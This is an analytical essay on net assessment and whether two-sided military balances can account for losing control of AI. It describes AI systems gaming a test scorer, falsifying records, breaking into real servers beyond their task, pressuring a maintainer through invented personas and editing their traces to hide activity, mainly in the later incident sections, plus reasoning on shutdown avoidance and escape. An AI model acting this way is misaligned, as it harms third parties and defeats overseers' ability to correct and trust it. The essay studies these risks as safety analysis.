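# Misaligned AI as a third party in the assessment of two-sided military competition

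## What is net assessment, and what does it mean to lose control of an AI?

Net assessment is a method for comparing the military strengths and weaknesses of rival states over the long run. American defence analysts developed it during the Cold War, and in 1973 the US Department of Defense set up a small office, the Office of Net Assessment, to practise it. Analysts usually compare two rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War or the United States and China today. They borrow terms from war games, calling their own side Blue and the rival Red. Their judgment, called a balance, describes how Blue and Red compare in one area, such as submarine warfare, and how that comparison is changing.

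An artificial intelligence (AI) system might come to act outside everyone's control, including that of the people who built it, and harm both Blue and Red. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the pairing of Blue and Red does not obviously cover it. Judging whether net assessment can account for this possibility requires a fairly precise understanding of what net assessors do and what "losing control" of an AI means.

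### The method

Andrew Marshall directed the Office from November 1973 until January 2015. He was an economist who came to the Pentagon from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He described net assessment as a "careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. Marshall wanted to know how each side trained its troops, supplied them and bought their equipment, and how its design habits affected costs and delivery times. A count of tanks is a poor guide to who would win a war if one army can repair its damaged tanks overnight and the other has to abandon them.

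According to the Department of Defense's list of key officials (2026), the Director of Net Assessment, under Directive 5111.11, compared US military capabilities and potential with those of "other countries or groups of countries" to find threats and opportunities. That wording covers alliances, but it is harder to apply to a danger that belongs to no country.

*Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit* (Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal, 2026), a literature review for a German defence institute, found that net assessment has no consistent theory or set of methods, but that its practitioners share an outlook. They judge Blue's forces only in relation to a challenger's. They diagnose the situation without prescribing what to do about it. They usually look ten to thirty years ahead, because a trend that hardly shows today can shift the distribution of power over that span. They also count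 industry, technology, demography and politics as power, along with armies.

Net assessors spend most of their effort on asymmetries, which are differences in kind between the two sides. If Blue and Red each have three hundred fighters of similar quality, there is little to analyze. If Blue has a few expensive ships and Red has many cheap missiles, or if Red's officers must wait for permission while Blue's may improvise, then one side may have an advantage that would not show up in an inventory, or a weakness it has not noticed.

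Analysts gather figures over many years, on the same basis for both sides, to see which way an asymmetry is moving. Marshall's office generally preferred simple trends to elaborate mathematical models, partly because the important quantities are often ones nobody has measured, such as morale or an ally's willingness to take part.

Trends are little guide to what happens when one side does something new, so analysts use scenarios and war games to study it. A scenario is a detailed account of how a situation might develop. In a war game, people playing Blue and Red take turns choosing moves, and umpires decide the consequences. Playing Red forces an analyst to consider the options from Red's position, which can reveal moves that nobody had listed. A single game is not a forecast, because it follows only one of very many possible paths and its outcome depends heavily on the umpires' assumptions.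 Analysts learn more from a series of games, where they can see which choices do well under many different assumptions.

Net assessment differs from ordinary strategic theory mainly in its attention to how bureaucracies really behave. In the early Cold War, RAND analysts tried to predict where the Soviet Union would base its bombers. They reasoned that a sensible government would put them deep in the interior along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where supply was assured and American bombers would have trouble reaching them. They overlooked inertia. The Soviet air force already had runways near the country's edges, built for shorter-range aircraft, and large organisations tend to keep using what they have. The American air force had also based its own bombers in vulnerable places, so the analysts could have seen from their own country that air forces don't always choose the safest bases. Net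 assessors learned from such cases to treat a rival as a collection of services, ministries and factories with their own routines and quarrels.

Marshall said that net assessment was "intended to be diagnostic", meaning that it should show where each side is efficient or inefficient and leave the choice of policy to the people in charge. An analyst who also has to sell a weapons programme has a motive to find the threat that the programme answers. Separating the two jobs removes one large source of bias, though not all bias. The same diagnosis can also serve different policies, since knowing a rival's habits and fears can help a government compete or negotiate arms control.

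### Soviet air defence

The case that people most often cite for the method concerns American bombers and the Soviet missiles meant to shoot them down.

The United States kept building long-range bombers after both sides had intercontinental ballistic missiles. In narrow nuclear terms, the Soviet Union had little reason to spend heavily on stopping the bombers, because American ballistic missiles could already destroy the country and anti-aircraft missiles were no use against those. A unified, calculating government might have accepted the exposure to bombers and spent the money elsewhere.

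Analysts at the Office of Net Assessment studied how Moscow spent its money year after year and saw that the Soviet defence bureaucracy answered each improvement in American bombers with more surface-to-air missile systems. It spread these systems along an enormous perimeter, since bombers can approach from many directions. The United States got more for its spending. Bombers were expensive, but it needed relatively few of them and could use them for many purposes, in conventional as well as nuclear war. The Soviet missile systems had only one use, and they had to cover the whole perimeter at once.

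If a dollar of American spending on bombers led Moscow to spend more than a dollar on air defence, the competition cost the Soviet Union more than it cost the United States, without any fighting. The Soviet economy was also smaller, so each dollar was a larger share of it, and money spent on air defence could not be spent on weapons able to attack the United States or its allies. Strategists call this cost imposition. The diagnosis was that the Soviet response was wasteful and predictable. Others drew from it the policy of building bombers partly to provoke that response.

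Besides air defence, the Soviet Union was paying for bunkers to protect its leaders. The CIA and the Pentagon at one point estimated that these took one to two percent of its national output, and the United States could have targeted them for far less than they cost to build. Some estimates put the whole Soviet defence burden near a quarter of national output, though Western analysts argued over that figure for decades.

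It is unclear how much the bombers added to Soviet spending. The analysts could predict that spending because the air-defence bureaucracy had such momentum, but a bureaucracy with that much momentum might have gone on buying missiles whatever the United States built. The claim that the Soviets over-invested in air defence is therefore better supported than the claim that American policy caused it. The strategy was also risky because it relied partly on Soviet leaders' fear of a surprise attack, and frightened leaders with nuclear weapons are more likely to misread a false alarm.

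The case also depends on the Soviet Union having been an opponent that changed slowly and had decades of budgets, deployments and procurement decisions behind it. If a rival adapts quickly and has no stable habits, a detailed model of its behaviour goes out of date soon after analysts finish it, and a government does better to stay flexible.

### The Office and its imitators

The Office was small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It was also secretive, which makes its record hard to judge from outside. The New York Times (2025) quoted the political scientist Eliot Cohen as recalling that some of its studies went to only one or two readers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a persistent critic, suspected waste, and in February 2025 asked the Pentagon for information on the net assessments the Office had produced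 since 2007.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, but in the same memo he also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). By late October 2025 he had restored it on a smaller budget, and according to Schäfer and colleagues, writing in July 2026, it no longer reports directly to the Secretary. The Department of Defense list of August 2026 still shows the Office and its director's post as disestablished, so the Office's exact status is unclear.

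In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, Yang (2025) feared that the office's closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and raise the risk of miscalculation between the United States and China. Net assessment has also spread beyond the Pentagon. Schäfer and colleagues describe a British office for net assessment and challenge, founded in 2021, which answers to the defence secretary, and a small cell at NATO headquarters. Russia's General Staff has a research centre for long-range comparisons of military power. Since the early 1990s, Chinese analysts have used a measure called Comprehensive National Power to weigh military, economic, political, technological and cultural strength together. Red therefore assesses Blue too, though in both Russia and China the work is closer to operational planning than it was in Marshall's office, and the analysts have less independence.

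### Misaligned AI

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run a large network of adjustable numbers on a vast quantity of examples or practice tasks, score the results, and change the numbers to improve the scores. Training conveys the developers' intentions to the system only as far as the examples and scores capture them.

The score used to train an AI system may be a poor measure of what its developers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted it to win races, but it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and it collected a high score without finishing the course. A subtler problem can arise even when the score is right, because two different aims may lead to the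 same behaviour during training. The developers then find out which aim the system has learned only when circumstances change, and a war would change many of them at once.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. "Pursues" here describes behaviour, meaning that the system steers towards an outcome and tries another route if one is blocked. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense, even if it has no desires.

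Misalignment is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems, and a hypothetical example can help distinguish them. An air force uses an AI system to allocate spare parts, and the developers trained it to raise the share of aircraft that squadrons report as ready to fly.

If the system misreads a new format for part numbers and sends tyres to the wrong base, that is an ordinary malfunction. The system is failing at its task, and its errors serve no goal. If an officer takes a bribe and has the system route engines to a private buyer, that is misuse, because the system does what its user wants and the bad aim is the officer's. The system is misaligned if, without any malfunction or misuse, it has learned to delay the parts that inspectors need because inspectors then ground fewer aircraft and reported readiness goes up. It is competently raising reported readiness at the expense of actual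 readiness.

Real incidents rarely fit neatly into one category. Someone might misuse an AI system by instructing it to spread across computer networks and resist removal, and then lose control of it.

### Losing control

The air force in the example still has control, because once someone notices the pattern, engineers can retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control means that no person or institution can reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It might happen because the system has copied itself to machines its operators cannot reach, or because it hides what it is doing well enough that nobody sees a reason to intervene. It might also happen without any resistance from the system, if the air force depends on it so heavily that switching it off would ground the fleet.

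"No person or institution" is a demanding condition, and it matters when there are two rivals. If Red's spies steal an AI system from Blue and Red's engineers then run it, Blue has lost something valuable, but Red controls the system. An analyst can count the theft in an ordinary two-sided comparison as a gain for Red and a loss for Blue. Loss of control, as used here, requires that neither Blue nor Red can stop the system.

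A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts in the world outside anyone's control. Most misaligned systems are not rogue, because they produce bad results under supervision until somebody corrects them. Loss of control also comes in degrees, since operators may lose control of one copy of a system or all of them, for an hour or permanently.

None of this requires the system to hate anyone. The usual argument for why runs through shutdown. Take a system that plans ahead towards some outcome, and let V be the weight it gives to that outcome. Let p be the chance of the outcome if the system keeps running, q the chance if its operators switch it off, and c the cost of avoiding the switch, in the same units as V. Then avoiding shutdown serves the system's aim whenever

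(p − q) × V > c.

A system can meet the inequality without malice or feeling, and almost regardless of which outcome it steers towards. A system steering towards next year's readiness figures, for example, will usually do better if it is still running next year and has wider access to databases, more computing power and fewer people able to overrule it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final aims lead to similar intermediate ones. Some of those intermediate aims bring the system into conflict with its operators. Consciousness is neither necessary for a system to meet the inequality nor enough to make it harmful.

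The argument holds only if the system plans far enough ahead for shutdown to matter, represents the fact that people can shut it down, and has some means of preventing them, and critics question these conditions. Training may also produce a system that accepts correction, which in the terms above means that resisting carries a very high cost c, or that the aim itself includes deferring to its operators. Much of the disagreement among AI alignment researchers is about how far training achieves this in capable systems and whether it holds in situations that the developers never tested.

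A system can do serious damage without meeting those conditions. The spare-parts program never resists anyone, but if nobody checks whether the readiness reports are accurate, the air force goes to war with aircraft that cannot fly.

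## What does a comparison of two rivals leave out when an AI could escape both?

Damage to one side is easier to record in a comparison of Blue and Red than damage to both. If Blue's air force cannot trust its readiness reports, Blue is weaker than it looked, and an analyst who finds out corrects the balance in Red's favour. But if a rogue AI crippled the ports and power grids of both countries equally, their relative strength might hardly change, and an analyst who tracked only relative strength would report a stable balance.

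A competition to build advanced AI can end in at least three ways: Blue leads and people keep control of the technology, Red leads and people keep control, or nobody has control. An analyst drawing up a balance weighs the first two outcomes against each other and assumes that one of them will happen, which leaves out the chance that nobody has control.

A comparison of two rivals could leave out the chance of losing control of an AI with little harm if that chance were fixed. A comparison of American and Chinese submarines can leave out asteroid strikes because they are equally likely whatever either navy builds. Loss of control belongs in the comparison if the competition changes how likely it is.

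### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence carries three risks. By AGI they mean AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is the far more capable AI that might soon follow.

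One risk of a race for superintelligence is that the United States could be overtaken, since at most one side can win. China does not seem, at least in public, to be racing, so Washington could provoke a contest and then lose it.

Another is war. A race would automate warfare faster and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win the same war. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack first. Rendall and colleagues don't treat any of this as certain. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and they note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it.

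Net assessors have studied both of these dangers since the Cold War, but loss of control to the AI itself is less familiar. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it more likely because AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. Racing developers would have less time for alignment research and would move money and people away from it. Their governments would find it harder to cooperate on safety, and secrecy would hamper public debate about the risks. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

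Scholars of international relations usually describe the world as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state that commanded a superintelligence might become such an authority. Rendall and colleagues write that if the superintelligence escaped, it "might itself become the hierarch", and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

Whether "drastically" is fair depends on how likely an escape is, which nobody knows. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some experts think loss of control is implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but an AI can seek power without getting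 it. The weaker claim, that the analysis is incomplete, holds as long as the chance of escape is more than negligible and racing raises it.

### Two races on the same hardware

Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon in 2018, drew a related distinction for an audience of technologists and policymakers. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) argued that the United States is in two races. Strategists understand the first, which is a competition with China for economic and military supremacy. The second is a race towards superintelligence, in which humanity runs against time and its own creations. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe," he said. He wanted the United States to dominate the race with China, but said the race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived".

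Beall's distinction separates two goals, but many actions that serve one affect the other. The same chips, data centres and researchers can produce a better targeting system or a step towards superintelligence. Beall called for deregulation and faster adoption of AI in the armed forces, and in the same talk warned that nobody can yet build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. These positions are compatible, since an army can put existing AI into its supply depots without anyone training a more powerful model. He also asked for alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and for a treaty with Beijing. But an analyst who adopted his distinction would have to assess how every measure affects both races, and a balance between Blue and Red covers only one of them.

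### A worked example

These invented numbers show how the omission can reverse a conclusion. Formal race models derive such numbers from assumptions about each side's incentives. Suppose Blue can hold back or race. If it holds back, there is a 2 percent chance that nobody keeps control of the AI, and if someone does keep control, Blue has a 55 percent chance of leading. Racing raises the first chance to 20 percent and the second to 65 percent.

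| | Blue holds back | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| Blue leads, given that someone keeps control | 55% | 65% |
| Nobody keeps control | 2% | 20% |
| Blue leads and people keep control | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Red leads and people keep control | 44.1% | 28.0% |

An analyst with a two-sided table sees only the top row and records a gain of ten points. Blue's real prospects are its chance of leading multiplied by the chance that someone keeps control. That comes to 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.539 if Blue holds back and 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 if it races. Racing has therefore made Blue slightly less likely to lead with the technology under control. Yet its odds against Red have improved from about 1.2 to 1 to nearly 1.9 to 1, because Red's chance of the same outcome fell far more than Blue's.

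The result is sensitive to the 20 percent figure. If racing raised the chance of losing control to less than about 17 percent, it would increase Blue's chance of leading with control intact.

Even then, Blue might be wrong to race, because some outcomes are worse than others. Give a Blue lead a value of 1, loss of control a value of 0, and a Red lead some value r. With the numbers in the table, racing is better only if r is below about −0.12, which would mean that a world led by Red is worse than one that nobody controls. Some officials might believe this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

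If racing raised the chance of losing control to only 10 percent, officials would have more room to disagree about whether to race. Racing would be right only for those who put r, their rating of how tolerable a Red lead would be, below about 0.37. A table of relative strength leaves out this judgment, although differences over it may explain much of the disagreement about racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would reject the example's premise. In 2024 he argued that the United States should race partly for safety, because a bigger lead would give it more time to work on alignment and so could lower the chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race, and that Washington could then make Beijing accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.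 The plan also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

The last objection seems the strongest, and net assessment is well suited to examining it. Marshall's analysts learned what the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy would do by studying how it had spent its money for years. An analyst could likewise study whether AI developers slow down when they are ahead or treat every lead as a reason to go faster.

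### Habit or method?

A net assessor could fairly answer that the method allows adding a row for loss of control. The Office's charter covered "groups of countries" as well as single ones, and anyone comparing alliances has to judge how parties that neither Blue nor Red commands will behave. Net assessors also consider much besides weapons and look decades ahead. The Nation's *The Man From ONA* quotes a 1998 Defense News article that described Marshall's office as a funder of innovative studies.

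It also held a summer study on AI in 2016. Daniels and Chang (2021) drew on that study in *National Power After AI*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They criticised the assumption that the side that adopts AI soonest and most widely will win, partly because it ignores accidents and new vulnerabilities. They compared strategists to people preparing for a match whose rules, pitch and even players may be changing.

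Daniels and Chang treat a major technology as a change of environment, like the start of an ice age, to which some states adapt better than others. Such a change can create new sources of power, as railways did for countries with access to steel. It can also make old sources matter more or less, and they expect AI to make a large population less important and good scientists more important. It can even alter what states try to do, as industrialisation did by making higher productivity an alternative to conquest. They count the ability to manage the safety and security of AI systems among the new sources of power.

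This largely answers the charge of rigidity. But Daniels and Chang define power as a state's relative capability to get what it wants, so an AI accident matters in their framework mainly because one country handles it better than another. Unlike an ice age, a severe enough loss of control over AI might leave no states whose adaptation could be compared.

So the defence is right that an analyst may investigate anything, but only partly right about the balance that results. A balance is a relative judgment, and no relative judgment can express the chance that both sides lose. On paper, this is easy to fix by reporting that chance beside the balance. The Office's secrecy makes it hard to check whether it ever did so.

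### How American intelligence agencies classify AI

Each year the US intelligence agencies send Congress a public assessment of threats to the country. It surveys dangers, mainly those of the coming year, and is not meant as a net assessment, but it shows the categories officials use to sort them.

In the 2026 edition, released on 18 March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) put AI under the heading "Technological Challenges", next to quantum computing. It wrote mostly about leadership, covering the advantage of moving first, the importance of advanced chips, and China's aim of displacing the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. Two sentences address control. In one, the agencies called it essential that humans "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In the other, which follows a list of military and intelligence uses, they warned that these uses need careful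 engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. The agencies did not explain in those pages how people might lose control, how likely that was, or what the warning signs would be.

Under cyber threats, they named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and criminal and activist hackers. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent than in the previous two editions, but more as a force that shapes other threats than as an actor.

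Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went a little further when she presented the assessment to a House committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Here the machines themselves are the source of the threat. She gave no example of such a machine, and the case she did describe, from August 2025, involved people using an AI tool for extortion.

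The agencies do assess dangers that countries share, and in their pages on space they warn that a nuclear explosion in orbit would harm every country's satellites. Analysts can track that danger by watching Russia, which is developing the satellite that would carry the weapon, but with a rogue AI there may be no government to watch.

### What a rogue AI lacks

Some parties without a territory already appear in threat assessments. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that al-Qaeda has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, names its most dangerous branches and describes what they want. To enter any party in a balance, analysts need roughly this: a way to tell who it is, some idea of its aims, an estimate of its resources, and a record that shows how these are changing. A rogue AI falls short on each count, though not equally. (RAND's category of "artificial entities" is one attempt to give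 such systems a place.)

A misaligned AI's identity is uncertain because software can copy itself. If a rogue system makes a thousand copies and someone later alters half of them, it is unclear whether analysts should count one opponent, two or a thousand. States also split up, but they do so rarely and usually in public.

A rogue AI's aims are hard to infer from its behavior in training, and testing may not reveal them either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response. Analysts might still predict some of what a rogue AI would do, because the argument about shutdown suggests that one with almost any long-range aim would try to keep running and gather resources.

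A rogue AI's resources are hard to account for because it would start with none of its own and run on computers that belong to somebody else. Any data centre it used would already be counted as Blue's or Red's, so counting the AI as a third party means subtracting those assets from the side that lost them, which may not have noticed the loss. The AI might also find human partners. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagines one sending its code to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". An analyst in Washington might then see only that Red had become stronger.

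The lack of a record is probably the most serious obstacle for net assessors, who built their reputation on long series of data on budgets and deployments. A system that has not yet escaped has no history as a rogue AI. Analysts can still look for early signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, treats this as a problem of "indications and warning", the intelligence practice of watching for signs that come before an attack. The data would have to come largely from systems still under supervision, and would cover what those systems can do and how often they get around restrictions. Rendall and colleagues consider present measurements of AI capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate, so even this series would start from poor data.

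## Have AI systems already acted outside their developers' control?

AI systems have acted outside their developers' control for days or weeks at a time. In the spring and summer of 2026, systems from two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. All were agents, AI models that can use tools such as a web browser and work through many steps without waiting for a person. In the best-documented cases, they were taking tests of hacking skill, which developers run to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it.

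An analyst including such a case in a comparison of Blue and Red would want to know whether the agents were still working on their assigned task, whether they stayed independent after people discovered what they were doing, and whether their actions crossed a national border or involved a government.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each agent should have worked alone and without internet access, but between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI summarised the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and wrote in the accompanying technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded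 four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

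Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags, without the break-in.

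The agents were therefore pursuing a passing score instead of the demonstration of skill that OpenAI wanted, which makes them misaligned, like the spare-parts program. According to OpenAI, some agents went further and stopped reasoning about their own task. They began collecting access and credentials for the group, which some of them called a "swarm". One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Others risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the rest.

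Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims predicts this interest in access and resources. The agents also showed a limited kind of interest in concealment. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the agent records they checked, all of them small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

Some agents refused to take part. One called the break-in "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop a transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then carried on when an agent it didn't know posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as permission, which ought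 to worry anyone who plans to put such agents under military command.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving each other notes during training in May. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, engineers took the service offline. They later rebuilt it, which erased the board. Tests resumed on 7 July.

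By 8 July the agents had a new board. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, so erasing the messages had not removed the habit. This is the clearest evidence in the case of agents regaining some independence after people intervened, although those people did not yet understand what they had found.

OpenAI has not reported any agents remaining outside its control once it understood what was happening. Much of the attack had already faded by then. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The remaining agents then attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with its cloud systems. An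 alert that day finally led to a full investigation. OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and later quarantined the main model.

The outside investigation had limits. Its three authors spent six days at OpenAI, used AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the records, and could not question the main model. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigators to ask that question, The Decoder reported.

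### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest run dated from April.

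In this case, Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other and left internet access open, so the models did not have to escape. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access and that everything it encountered was simulated. The three models involved behaved differently as evidence built up that this was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data and continued after writing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had written early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' date was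 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped without prompting when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic wrote that it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That judgement seems fair for the research model but is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking in all four of its runs after it had recognised that its target was a real company. Anthropic thinks the newer models may be better behaved, but admits that three uncontrolled cases cannot show this.

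### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same week that Anthropic was notifying victims. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

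Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are rough, since most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

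The agent's methods were strange, but it was still trying to complete its exercise. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such cases "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them, so some of the work carried over even though each run stopped when AISI ended it.

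### Agents on government websites

The cases that involved governments matter more to a net assessor, though they did less damage. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September and said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

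OpenAI also disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. At the Department of Education, they found keys for requesting data but gathered only public information. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second such pause in three months.

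In these cases the agents seem to have overstepped their instructions while gathering information for assigned work. Neither the American nor the Australian accounts describe an agent that kept going after it was discovered. But the Australian case crossed a border, and OpenAI's notice came at least ten weeks after the intrusion.

Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider reports that Transluce also saw uncontrolled activity on sites belonging to the Justice and Commerce departments and five US states, but could not tie all of it to OpenAI. An official who found such an intrusion during a crisis might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack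 had already compromised it. An AI agent could put a state in that position without orders from any rival.

### The delay before anyone knew

| Case | Agents' activity | When people learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack began 11 July | OpenAI noticed on 19 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April | Anthropic found them on 24 July | About 12 weeks or more |
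| AISI's exercise | Began 25 July | AISI noticed on 28 July | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September | At least 10 weeks |

The victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. Hugging Face noticed the breach and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

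There have probably been more cases than the known ones. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported further sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Later that month, *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian article relaying a report from the German newspaper Bild, said that OpenAI had notified dozens of other website owners. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

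This makes the apparent surge of summer 2026 hard to interpret. Agents became more capable, but developers also started looking for incidents. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest breach until an embarrassing incident at another company prompted it to search. Disclosure is also largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. Monthly incident counts would therefore partly reflect how hard companies had searched and how much they chose to publish.

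### Could the agents have survived on their own?

A developer can stop an agent that runs on the developer's computers. To keep running after that, the agent would have to replicate itself by getting a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto machines the developer does not control. It would also need enough computing power to run the copy and a way to keep it running while people searched for it.

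Agents in these incidents succeeded at parts of this. OpenAI's agents ran code on other companies' servers and launched later attacks from a machine rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Mythos 5 opened an email account and an account at the software library, but failed in several attempts to get money for a phone number. The message boards and abandoned accounts let agents continue work that earlier agents had left.

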